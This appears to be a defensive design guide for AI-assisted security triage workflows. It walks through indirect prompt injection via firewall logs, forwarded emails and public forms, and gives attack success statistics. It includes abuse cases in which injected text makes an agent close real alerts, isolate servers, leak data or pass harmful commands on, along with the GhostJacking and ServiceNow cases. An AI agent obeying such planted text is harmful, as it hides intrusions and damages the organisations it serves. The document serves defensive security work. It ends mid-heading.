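# Designing AI-assisted security triage workflows to withstand hostile and malformed input

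## How an AI-assisted triage workflow works

An AI-assisted triage workflow automatically receives a security alert or report, has a language model assess it, and then labels, closes, escalates or acts on it. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. These workflows belong to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for signs of a break-in. In *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David S describes the usual staff as analysts who sort alerts, engineers who look after the tools, some management and, in some SOCs, people who study attackers.

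A detection tool raises an alert when some activity matches a pattern worth checking. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but an analyst has to review each one to find out, in a first sorting called triage. A junior analyst claims an alert, looks up related information, records the findings, and either closes the ticket or passes it to a senior colleague with wider access.

### Logs, alerts and playbooks

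Detection starts from logs, the records that firewalls, servers, laptops and applications keep of their own activity. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers them into one central store. The sources use different formats, so the platform has to parse each record and give equivalent fields, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress", the same name. It also has to reconcile timestamps from different time zones. It then raises an alert when records match a rule or deviate from a baseline of normal activity.

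The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that alert rules can be so lax that real incidents raise no alert, or can fire so often that they overwhelm analysts, who then miss real incidents or get to them late. The second problem, known as alert fatigue, is more common because security teams prefer to collect too much data.

A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) acts after an alert is raised. It runs playbooks, which are predefined sets of actions for particular kinds of event, such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking credentials. These disruptive responses are called containment. Automated containment keeps pace with automated attacks, but its mistakes take effect just as quickly. A badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and cut off a working system, which is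 why the Australian Cyber Security Centre considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team.

Between the alert and the playbook there has traditionally been a person reading. The language model goes there.

### One alert, six stages

In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou followed a real alert through an assistant they had built for a university SOC.

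The first stage is arrival. An intrusion detection system reported that a machine on the university's network had made an encrypted connection to an outside address, and that the traffic matched the signature of a known backdoor's control server. The report became a ticket, which started a run (one execution of the workflow on one item).

The workflow then parses the alert, extracting the source address, destination, port, signature and time as separate values it can search for. Ordinary code can do this for a well-formed alert, but in the university's assistant the model extracted the values from the ticket's text.

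Enrichment adds information missing from the alert. The assistant pulled the matching network logs, then queried VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged its IP address. The assistant then found the machine's internal address in a second log store, used address assignment records to identify the device name, and looked up the device's owner in the staff directory.

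In the assessment stage, the model wrote a report stating that the repeated outbound connections looked like malware contacting its operator's server. The report included the evidence and recommended isolating the computer and blocking the domain and address.

A person or software then decides what to do about the report, and action follows. In the university SOC, the assistant's part ended with the report, and an analyst made the decision. Other workflows let software decide, act, or both, and most of the risk depends on which of these steps software handles.

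Each lookup in the enrichment stage was a tool call, a request by the model for software to carry out an operation. The model only produces text, so surrounding code detects the request in that text, performs the search, and adds the result to the model's next input. The university's model also chose the order of its lookups, basing each one on the previous result. A language model that chooses its own sequence of tool calls is an agent. A simpler workflow without an agent can use fixed code to make the same lookups every time, then prompt the model for a single label at the end.

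### What the model adds to fixed rules

A fixed rule only checks whether traffic matches a pattern. One of the university's rules looked for a variant of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The variant hides the commands with a function called REVERSE. The rule fired on a request to one of the organisation's web servers. The assistant at first gave weight to the signature and to VirusTotal detections, called the alert malicious, and advised isolating the server and blocking the sender. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and the assistant changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

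No pattern-matching rule could have made that correction, because it requires some understanding of what a filename is. Microsoft says its agent for handling suspicious emails also tries to infer a message's intent from context, while older filters apply static rules. A model can also interpret an unfamiliar log format and write the closing report, which analysts find tedious. But in the image case, the model reached the right answer only after a person asked the right question.

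The model also lacks local knowledge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a longer field study of the same assistant, describes 15 alerts that shared a signature for a kind of network tunnel. The model marked them uncertain, and analysts closed them as benign. The analysts knew that students on that network regularly set up such tunnels, information that none of the model's tools could have supplied.

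### Why instructions and data run together

The text that a model receives is its prompt. In a triage workflow, the prompt joins the operator's instructions ("assess this alert"), the alert and the lookup results into one sequence. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post the NCSC published in December 2025. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can use parameterised queries to guarantee that it never executes a value as a command. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of one) from all the text so far, whether the operator or a stranger wrote it.

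Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the text's author instead of the operator. It is indirect when it arrives inside data that the model was asked to examine. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Security data offers many opportunities for the same trick because attackers choose the contents of many log fields, including the web address requested and the username tried (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026, *Poisoning the Watchtower*).

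Developers can make injection harder by training models to favour the operator's instructions and by marking which parts of a prompt are data. David C argues that neither measure creates a real boundary between instructions and data, and that injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone without those privileges can manipulate into using them. If the model has tools, the designer should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything with them that direct access would allow. For example, an attacker could mislead readers through a model that can only write reports, or take machines offline through one that can isolate computers.

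### Three degrees of autonomy

At the lowest degree of autonomy, the model only advises. The university's assistant works this way. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, and code checks the arguments of each call. A run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. Much everyday use is even more informal. A research survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), summarises ten months of data from one organisation in which 45 analysts sent a model 3,090 queries. The largest group, 31%, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% concerned drafting or editing text.

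At the next level of autonomy, the model labels and closes items. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, introduced in March 2025 and now generally available, starts automatically when an employee reports a suspicious email. It classifies the report and resolves it if it looks like a false alarm. This is attractive because, according to Microsoft, more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false positives. The danger at this level is suppression, in which an attacker gets a real attack labelled harmless, left out of a summary or closed. Analysts may never look at a closed item again.

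At the highest degree of automation, the workflow carries out containment itself, and practitioners disagree about whether it should. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. One analyst called automated response too risky. Another thought delay was worse than error, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument works for accounts but less well for the cases a SOC manager raised, a blocked partner domain or an isolated critical server, where business stops until the error is fixed. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a model for parts of incident response, and the security chiefs interviewed generally regarded automation as unavoidable at their alert volumes. For triage, most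 interviewees preferred assistance to automation.

### Evidence of use and benefit

Security operations centers (SOCs) widely use AI, but often informally. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a sponsored survey with 444 qualified responses, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools and 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

Fewer studies have measured the benefit on real alerts. In the NDSS workshop study, the two researchers who had built the assistant worked as entry-level analysts and triaged eight tickets from the university's queue twice each, once by hand and once with the assistant. They alternated which method they used first, because an analyst already knows what is in a ticket the second time. Triage was faster with the assistant on seven of the eight tickets, and Banstola and colleagues reported an average time saving of about 40%. Adding up their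 published times gives a slightly lower figure and shows how much the order mattered.

| Order of the two passes | Tickets | Total by hand | Total with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 4 | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| Assistant first | 4 | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |
| Both | 8 | 105 min 8 s | 67 min 41 s | 36% |

Familiarity with the tickets favors the assistant in the top row and the human in the middle one. Comparing only first encounters avoids this problem. The four tickets first handled manually took nearly 16 minutes on average, while the four first handled with the assistant took about 10, a saving of 37%. The reported time saving therefore holds after accounting for order, but this comparison uses only four different tickets per side, timed by the tool's own makers, who acknowledge the bias. The one slower ticket required decoding a network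 payload, which the researcher had to do manually with or without the assistant.

In the longer field study, six other analysts used the assistant on 108 live tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30 to 50% for the three heaviest users, but the baseline is the analysts' recollection of how long manual work took, and the recorded times for one of the three are ambiguous. The analysts also chose which tickets to use it on.

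Analysts reused all or part of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the action it had recommended, though in two of those cases someone had already taken it. The verdicts conflicted outright on seven tickets, and each time the assistant's was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The study did not measure accuracy, because the analysts read the draft before deciding. The models were also small enough to run on one in-house machine, so a stronger model might do better. Still, a workflow that acted on its own verdicts would have taken dozens of steps that experienced staff chose not to take.

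### A running example in its naive form

Consider a company whose triage workflow accepts items by three routes:

- alerts from its web firewall, which arrive through a webhook, an HTTP message that another system sends automatically;
- suspicious emails that staff forward to a security mailbox;
- reports from a public form where anyone can describe a vulnerability in the company's products.

The workflow can label an item, close it, open a ticket for an analyst, block a domain, or isolate a computer from the network.

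In the naive version, one model has access to all five tools. Any webhook message, email to the mailbox or submitted form starts a run. The software pastes the item's text under a standing instruction to investigate and respond, and gives the model the lookups it needs for enrichment. The model runs as an agent until it decides it has finished. The software executes every tool call immediately, under a single account with permission for everything.

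A caller is any person or system that can start a run or add text to what a run reads. This company has many callers: the firewall sends alerts that quote web requests written by outsiders, employees forward emails written by strangers, and anyone on the internet can submit the form. Most are untrusted callers, meaning that the workflow has not established their identity or good intent, and their text reaches the model in the same prompt as the company's instructions.

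The naive design is quick to build and will handle many ordinary items well, but it omits the stage that separates the model's assessment from the action. Suppose the firewall sends it the alert about the image "Reverse(1)", and the model makes the same first judgment as the university's assistant. No analyst is there to ask about the traffic, so the model calls the isolation tool and the company's web server goes offline.

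## Why to plan for hostile callers, and how to list what they can do

The visitor who requested the image "Reverse(1)" took the company's web server offline by accident. An attacker could send the same request to take it offline at any time.

Ordinary testing would probably not warn the company about this. Suppose it runs a thousand old alerts through the workflow, compares the verdicts with those its analysts reached, and finds ten mistakes. That 1% error rate is a reasonable estimate for similar alerts but a poor one for hostile input, because attackers look for inputs that make the workflow fail. If the first attempt doesn't work, they can change it and try again.

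### What retries do to a small failure rate

Suppose each hostile attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about even odds in 69. If the company cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same odds. That helps a lot if each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but very little if an attempt is one automated web request.

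The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Real attempts can violate this assumption, making the overall chance of success higher or lower than the formula predicts. If one of 100 wordings of a prompt injection always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who sends each wording once is certain to succeed.

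Published measurements on language models tend to fall below the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave figures from the security firm Gray Swan for one of Anthropic's models. VentureBeat took figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's safety report, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relayed results for two later models. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

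| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The gap probably exists because some attacks never work on a given model, however often someone sends them. Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. A company therefore cannot assume that a value of p taken from a model's published score holds for its own alerts.

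Varying the wording can raise an attacker's odds. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tried six styles of injected request on a small open model. The model obeyed about 14% of the time on average across the styles, but one style worked in half of the attempts. They estimate that an attacker who knew that style would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries by varying the wording, and a 93.6% chance by resending one prompt.

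An attacker can also tailor an attack's wording to its target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent built on a model from late 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that testers developed against that model succeeded 81% of the time.

Newer models resist prompt injection far better than older ones, but none is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competitors could see the whole conversation, whereas an outsider attacking a triage workflow often gets no reply and so learns less from each failure. But even at Opus 5's rate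 of 0.2%, about 350 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success, and a website can receive that many automated requests in minutes. A designer should work to lower the success rate, but should also assume that some attacks will succeed and consider what the attacker would gain.

### Use cases written for an attacker

Software designers often describe what a system should do through use cases, which each describe one complete interaction, such as a customer checking a balance at a cash machine. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted use cases to describe attacks. They wanted developers and customers to be able to read these descriptions without knowing the mathematical models that security specialists use. They define an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors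 that harms the system, one of the actors, or someone else with a stake in the system.

The definition of an abuse case requires actual harm. An outsider learning a secret key is not an abuse case until someone uses the key to read a message or change a record. Similarly, "the model follows an instruction in an email" is an incomplete abuse case for a triage workflow. The designer also has to describe the resulting harm to the company, such as an employee opening a malicious link because the workflow labelled the email harmless.

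McDermott and Fox also describe each attacker's resources, skills and long-term objectives. In their example, an online laboratory for security students, one actor is an amateur with borrowed tools and about 24 hours, and another is a professional with an organisation's backing and up to 90 days. They list a legitimate user who might turn hostile as a separate actor, so "malicious student" appears apart from "student". For each case, they also state the least privilege needed to cause the harm. Designers learn little from a case that assumes total control of a machine, because an attacker with that control can do anything.

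One case for the example company might involve an intruder who has found a flaw in the company's website and is copying customer records through it. They have several weeks, moderate skill and no limit on web requests, and they want to go unnoticed. The firewall flags some of the requests and raises an alert that quotes them. Wording in one request leads the model to classify the whole series as a routine scan, and the workflow closes the alert. The intruder keeps copying customers' data while the company's records show a resolved false alarm. The attack requires no privilege beyond the ability to visit the website.

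A list of accidental errors would record the same weakness as "the model sometimes mistakes attacks for scans". A more accurate model would make that error less frequent, but the entry doesn't mention an attacker, so it doesn't prompt the designer to consider retries, timing or motive. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) distinguishes errors from attacks using the example of a SOC assistant. A wrong severity rating counts as a successful attack only if an adversary had a feasible way to cause it and it defeated the assistant's purpose, for example by dropping a serious incident below the threshold for escalation. A harmless invented detail in a summary is a quality problem.

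McDermott and Fox deliberately leave abuse cases ambiguous and incomplete. They consider them unfit for high assurance, so a finished list cannot prove that a workflow is safe.

### Callers who mean no harm

Many callers who cause trouble are trying to help. Some send broken input, such as a log that stops halfway through a line. Others send sincere reports that are wrong, which language models have made easy to produce. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, a post for the security company Splunk, Nitu lists bug bounty programmes that closed or stopped paying after a flood of weak or automated submissions, including one for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

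A third group passes on someone else's hostile text. Employees who forward phishing emails and researchers who paste captured attacks into vulnerability reports as proof are doing what the company asked. They may be known and honest, but they still deliver a stranger's words to the model, so checking who sent an item does not establish who wrote its contents. Nitu's rule is to treat the report, its comments, its attachments and any linked page as evidence that can never change the workflow or decide its own verdict.

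The designer can list broken input in the same document by writing down the harm and leaving the attacker's motive blank. Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* points out that the technique extends beyond human threats, and cites a similar method for working out safety requirements for aircraft engines.

### From callers to fields to actions

The inventory goes in this order:

1. List every caller, including people who never contact the workflow but whose words end up in what it reads.
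2. For each caller, list every field they can write, both in the original item and in the lookups that follow from it.
3. Attach a provenance label to each field. This is a record, kept outside the model's control, of who could have written the data.
4. Trace each field to the decisions it can influence, and from there to the actions that follow.
5. Wherever an untrusted field reaches a harmful action or omission, write the abuse case.
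6. Rank the cases by how much harm they do and how easily the caller could bring them about.

Designers most often miss indirect callers. A web visitor whose request the firewall blocks has still written part of an alert, because the firewall logs what it blocked. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reported an August 2026 demonstration by the company Tenet in which the researchers' only access was sending a request they knew the firewall would refuse. An agent that later reviewed the log made harmful changes to the victim's settings. The researchers also found more than 2,700 exposed access tokens for a monitoring service, any of which would have let an outsider write entries directly into a company's logs.

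For the example company, the first three steps produce something like this:

| Item | Field | Who can write it | Provenance label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall alert | Rule name, time, whether the firewall blocked the request | The firewall | Company software |
| Firewall alert | Web address requested, browser description, submitted text | The visitor | Outsider |
| Firewall alert | Visitor's network address | The firewall, though the visitor chooses where to connect from | Outsider |
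| Forwarded email | Covering note | The employee | Employee |
| Forwarded email | Sender's name, subject, body, links, attachments | The original sender | Outsider |
| Vulnerability form | Every field | Anyone | Outsider |
| Lookup result | Text of a linked web page | The site's owner | Outsider |
| Lookup result | Earlier tickets | Analysts, and anyone whose words a ticket quotes | Outsider |

The first row is correct only if the message came from the firewall. In the naive version, anyone who finds the webhook's address can send a convincing fake alert, so every field should carry the outsider label until the workflow verifies the sender.

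Even when the firewall records a network address accurately, an attacker can exploit it by connecting through a business partner's network in the hope that the workflow blocks the partner. Earlier tickets can include summaries of an outsider's text, which are still partly that outsider's text, so the label has to follow the data through every rewrite. In the Tenet demonstration, one agent read a planted error and returned the attacker's suggested "fix" as part of its own analysis, and a second agent trusted it because it came from the first.

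Some fields that an outsider can write never reach the model. A log collector may shorten long values, drop fields it does not recognise, or convert unusual characters. Pandey and Bhujang also list browser descriptions, request contents and domain lookups as attacker-written, but how much of each one arrives depends on the pipeline. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, John Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that reach a SIEM in real use, then tested whether text planted in each field reached the agents and steered them. The published abstract does not name those fields or give success rates. A company can run the first half of the test itself by placing a harmless, recognisable phrase in each field and checking whether it appears in the model's prompt.

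Step four is quick for the naive design, but the result is bad. One model has a single prompt and every tool, so every field an outsider can write to can influence every action the workflow can take.

### What an attacker might want

Six goals cover most of what a hostile caller could seek from a triage workflow.

Attackers who are already breaking in will want to suppress alerts first, since a closed alert gives them more time. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, describes a triage agent in which changing one attacker-controlled field could alter the verdict while the reasoning still read well. Wilson advises monitoring silent closures before noisy escalations. A wrongly escalated alert at least gets a person's attention.

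In false containment, an attacker causes an outage without breaking into anything, by getting the company's own triage workflow to isolate a working server or block a domain the business depends on.

An attacker can also stop the analysis with input that makes a run crash, stall or refuse to continue. If failed items then disappear from view, the result is the same as suppression. If they pile up for analysts to review, the analysts can miss a real attack among them.

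Hostile callers can run up a defender's costs because a submission costs less to send than to process. The search company Elastic advises customers to resolve well-understood false alarms with fixed queries, because model calls are slower and more expensive. Staff time is even more expensive. Nitu estimates that manually triaging one bug report takes two or three hours, and sometimes more than six for a complex one.

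To extract data, an attacker needs access to something private and a way to send it out. A lookup that sends text to an outside service can provide that way out, even if it doesn't look like a messaging tool, and so can an automatic reply to the person who filed the report.

The last goal is execution, which means running the attacker's own code on the company's machines. A workflow with no tool for running code can still help the attacker if it puts a suggested command in a ticket read by an engineer or by a coding agent with broader permissions. The 2026 compromise of the coding tool Cline started with a workflow that triaged public issue reports.

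Seymour's abstract groups an attacker's gains differently, into suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and attacker-directed tool calls. Here, decoy investigations fall under running up cost, though they may be meant to draw analysts away from a real intrusion. Attacker-directed tool calls fall under false containment, extraction or execution, which are separate categories because they need different remedies.

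### Eight abuse cases for the example company

The rankings below are judgements about the naive version.

| Caller | What they write | Harm to the company | Goal | Harm | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the website | Text in a web request that the firewall logs | The workflow closes the alert and the theft of customer records continues | Suppression | High | Easy |
| Sender of a phishing email | Body of an email that an employee forwards | The workflow calls the email safe and the employee enters a password on a false page | Suppression | High | Easy |
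| Anyone who finds the webhook | A complete imitation alert | The workflow isolates the server that takes orders | False containment | High | Moderate |
| Anyone using the form | A report that asks for "supporting" lookups | Internal log data leaves in a query to an outside service | Extracting data | High | Moderate |
| Anyone using the form | A suggested fix | The ticket carries a harmful command to an engineer's coding agent, which runs it | Gaining execution | High | Hard |
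| Sender of a phishing email | A partner's genuine domain among hostile links | The workflow blocks the partner and orders stop | False containment | Medium | Easy |
| Anyone using the form | An attachment that the software cannot open | The run fails and later reports wait unread | Stopping analysis | Medium | Easy |
| Anyone using the form | Thousands of plausible reports | Model charges rise and analysts lose days | Running up cost | Medium | Easy |

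How easy an attack is depends on the access the caller needs, what they must know in advance, and how freely they can retry. The imitation alert is harder than the phishing email because the caller has to find the webhook and name a real server. The harmful command is harder still because it works only if a second reader acts on it.

Harm needs its own column because the attacks that succeed most often may do little damage. CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% across five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Some tasks succeeded much more often than average. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often, but CAISI still considered it worth guarding against because its consequences were so much worse. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%, so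 designers should be slow to dismiss a damaging attack just because it rarely works on the first attempt.

McDermott and Fox use the ranking to divide the budget, giving the most serious cases the strongest evidence of protection. They also warn against an overlong list, so two cases that differ only in a technical detail should become one. The company above does not need separate rows for text in a web address and text in a browser description, since both arrive in the same alert and feed into the same decision.

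### When the tool is internal

Engineers may object that planning for hostile callers suits a public service but would only slow down an internal tool that nobody outside the company can open. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) makes a sound version of this argument for Sieve, a tool in which an analyst asks a question about a log and a model writes code to answer it. The analyst already has permission to read the log, including any hostile lines, and the answer goes back to the person who asked, so the paper accepts lighter defences. For logs that outsiders partly write, though, it suggests additional controls, such as removing suspect text and having a person review the generated code before it runs on critical sources.

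The objection holds fully when no outsider can write anything the model reads, as with a tool that summarises the company's own patching schedule, though a disgruntled employee may still belong on the list of hostile callers. The objection holds partly when outsiders' text reaches the model but all the tool can do is show an answer to someone who checks it against the source.

Restricting a tool to employees does not protect it from hostile input if it reads text that outsiders wrote. *Pwn the Enterprise* gives an example from customer service, where public web forms automatically created cases that an internal assistant, with no public access, later read when an employee asked about them. Security tools are especially exposed to this problem because alerts describe what outsiders did. The first two steps of the inventory show whether a tool reads any fields that outsiders can influence,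 and a tool that reads none can skip most of the remaining steps.

The slowdown may be smaller than engineers fear. Aljumaily and colleagues measured ordinary work with and without policy checks, which are deterministic code that allows or refuses a proposed action regardless of the model's output. Under the strictest check, the agent finished 99% of harmless tasks with the larger of two models, the same as with no defence. With the smaller model, completion rose from 50% to 71%, because the check also stopped the model's own unauthorised calls. Adding a detector and marking untrusted text lowered the smaller model's completion rate to 44%. The study used small open models on 13 kinds of task, with 78 harmless runs for each arrangement, so the figures may not apply to a busy SOC.

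Human approval is a more plausible source of delay. In a simulation by the same researchers, a design that sent risky actions to a reviewer generated slightly more than one approval request for every two harmless tasks. A company that has ranked its abuse cases can require approval only for isolating servers and closing serious alerts, and let the workflow label routine scans without it.

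## Deciding who may start a run and with whose permissions

The inventory for the example company labelled some alert fields "company software", on the condition that the firewall had really sent them. Checking that condition keeps strangers from starting runs through the webhook, but it is easy to expect too much of the check. When a message arrives, the workflow has to settle three separate matters:

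- who sent the message (authentication);
- whether that sender may start this workflow (authorisation);
- who wrote the content (provenance).

A valid signature proves only who sent a message. A company's backup server might sign its messages correctly, but it still shouldn't be allowed to start a run that can isolate computers. And when the firewall signs an alert that quotes a visitor's web request, the signature proves that the firewall sent the alert, but the quoted text still comes from the visitor.

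### Verifying a webhook

The sender and receiver of a webhook share a secret key. For each message, the sender computes a keyed hash, a short value derived from the message and the key, and attaches it as a signature. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching signature, and changing a single character of the message changes the hash.

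The usual keyed hash is HMAC-SHA256. Zapier, an automation service, gives sample code for Standard Webhooks, a shared specification, which computes:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, message ID + "." + timestamp + "." + raw body)

The raw body is the exact sequence of bytes that arrived. If the receiver parses the message and writes it out again before checking the signature, the spacing or field order may change and a genuine signature will fail. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* warns that a proxy or load balancer can also cause this failure by altering the message in transit. GitHub also tells developers never to compare signatures with the ordinary equality operator. That operator can stop at the first wrong character, so a caller who measures response times may learn how much of a guess was right. A constant-time comparison takes the same time wherever the strings differ.

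A signature alone doesn't stop a replay, in which someone captures a genuine message and sends it again. A replayed month-old alert could make the workflow isolate a server that engineers have since repaired. The receiver should reject messages with old timestamps, and the Standard Webhooks libraries allow five minutes by default. DocSpring's *Verifying Signatures* explains that the timestamp has to be part of the signed message, or an attacker could replace it.

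To stop replays within those five minutes, the receiver records each message ID and refuses to process the same message twice. Svix's *Replay attack* notes that the receiver only has to keep each ID for as long as the tolerance window. If the receiver accepts timestamps up to five minutes in the past or future, a message stamped five minutes ahead by a fast clock stays acceptable for ten minutes, so the receiver should keep each ID for at least that long.

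Some platforms leave the ID out of the signature. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* recommends using the delivery ID to protect against replays, but GitHub's signature covers only the body. An attacker who captured a delivery could change the ID and keep a valid signature. For these platforms, the receiver can instead record an event identifier from inside the signed body, or a hash of the whole body.

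Refusing duplicates can also lose genuine alerts. If the receiver records an alert's ID but crashes before saving the alert, it would refuse a redelivered copy, because GitHub keeps the same ID when someone requests a redelivery. The receiver can avoid this by saving the ID and the alert in one database transaction, which either completes or has no effect.

Companies also need to replace keys from time to time, and accepting both the old and new keys for a while prevents lost messages. TabaPay, a payments company, keeps the previous key valid for 48 hours, according to its *Verifying webhook signatures*. If a key is known to have leaked, however, the overlap gives the thief more time to use it, so the company should revoke it immediately and ask the sender to redeliver any messages that failed.

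In pseudocode, the checks go in this order:

```
on_webhook(request):
    body = request.raw_bytes          # leave unparsed for now

    # Who sent it?
    signed = request.id + "." + request.timestamp + "." + body
    if no key in current_keys("firewall") makes
       constant_time_equal(hmac_sha256(key, signed),
                           request.signature) true:
        reject and log
    if abs(now - request.timestamp) > 5 minutes:
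        reject and log

    # May this sender start this workflow?
    alert = parse(body)
    if ("firewall", alert.type) not in permitted_starts:
        reject and log

    # Who wrote each part?
    snapshot = add_provenance_labels(alert)

    in one database transaction:
        if request.id is on record:
            return "already received"
        record request.id for at least 10 minutes
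        save snapshot
        queue run(snapshot, account = "triage-firewall")
    return "accepted"
```

A drifting clock or a botched key change will make this code reject real alerts, which helps an intruder as much as a wrong verdict does. Someone should therefore get a warning when a known sender's messages start being rejected or stop arriving.

### The confused deputy

The last step before queuing a run assigns it an account, and a bad choice there can undo all the earlier checks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the danger with an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have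 permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy noted that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. A triage workflow that has safely labelled reports for a year can go wrong in the same way when someone adds a tool for blocking domains.

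Forbidding the billing file's name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have needed a change whenever someone added another. Tymshare instead let programs choose explicitly between the two authorities, so a request to open the billing file under the user's authority would fail. That helped until some programs needed more than two authorities and the same problem came up with permissions unrelated to files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not pass one they didn't have.

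David C at the NCSC described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". This is the same confused deputy problem, but a language model makes it harder to solve. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could assign an authority to each. Nobody can rely on a model to identify whose request a tool call serves, so ordinary code has to set fixed permissions for the run before the model processes any input.

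### Caller's rights, minimal rights and full rights

| Permissions of the run | Suitable for | What hostile text could use |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's own | An employee asking about logs they may already read | Everything that employee may do |
| A fixed minimal account | Alerts and reports that start runs automatically | The few operations that account allows |
| The workflow's full rights | Work that no outsider's text can reach | Every tool the workflow has |

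Running with the caller's permissions would have protected the billing file, but it doesn't suit most triage. A member of the public has no permissions in the company's systems, so a run on their behalf couldn't look anything up. This approach also protects only against the caller, not against text the caller passes on. If the head of IT forwards a phishing email, a model with the head of IT's permissions reads the phisher's text. An employee's run should get only the permissions that both the employee and the workflow's account for that route have.

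Running an agent with the caller's permissions also requires a reliable check of the caller's identity. AppOmni, a security company, found a serious flaw in this check in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle IT requests. Outside chat programs needed a secret token to pass messages to ServiceNow's assistant, but according to AppOmni the token was the same for every customer. The assistant then matched the sender to an employee's account by email address alone. Anyone with the token and an administrator's email address could make an AI agent act with that administrator's permissions, and AppOmni used this to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but it accepted the answer through the same channel, so the impersonator could approve their own request.

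AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow fixed it for the customers it hosts. ServiceNow's description in the public vulnerability record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, confirms that someone without an account could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The record, published on 12 January 2026, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 on the standard CVSS 4.0 scale. It does not mention the shared token or the email matching, so this report relies on AppOmni for those details, and AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents.

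For alerts and reports that arrive automatically, the best choice is usually a fixed account with minimal permissions, with a separate account for each route. This doesn't remove the confused deputy problem, because a stranger who steers the model can still use the account's permissions. Each account should therefore have only the permissions that the company would let anyone who can write to its route use.

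### The claude-code-action flaws

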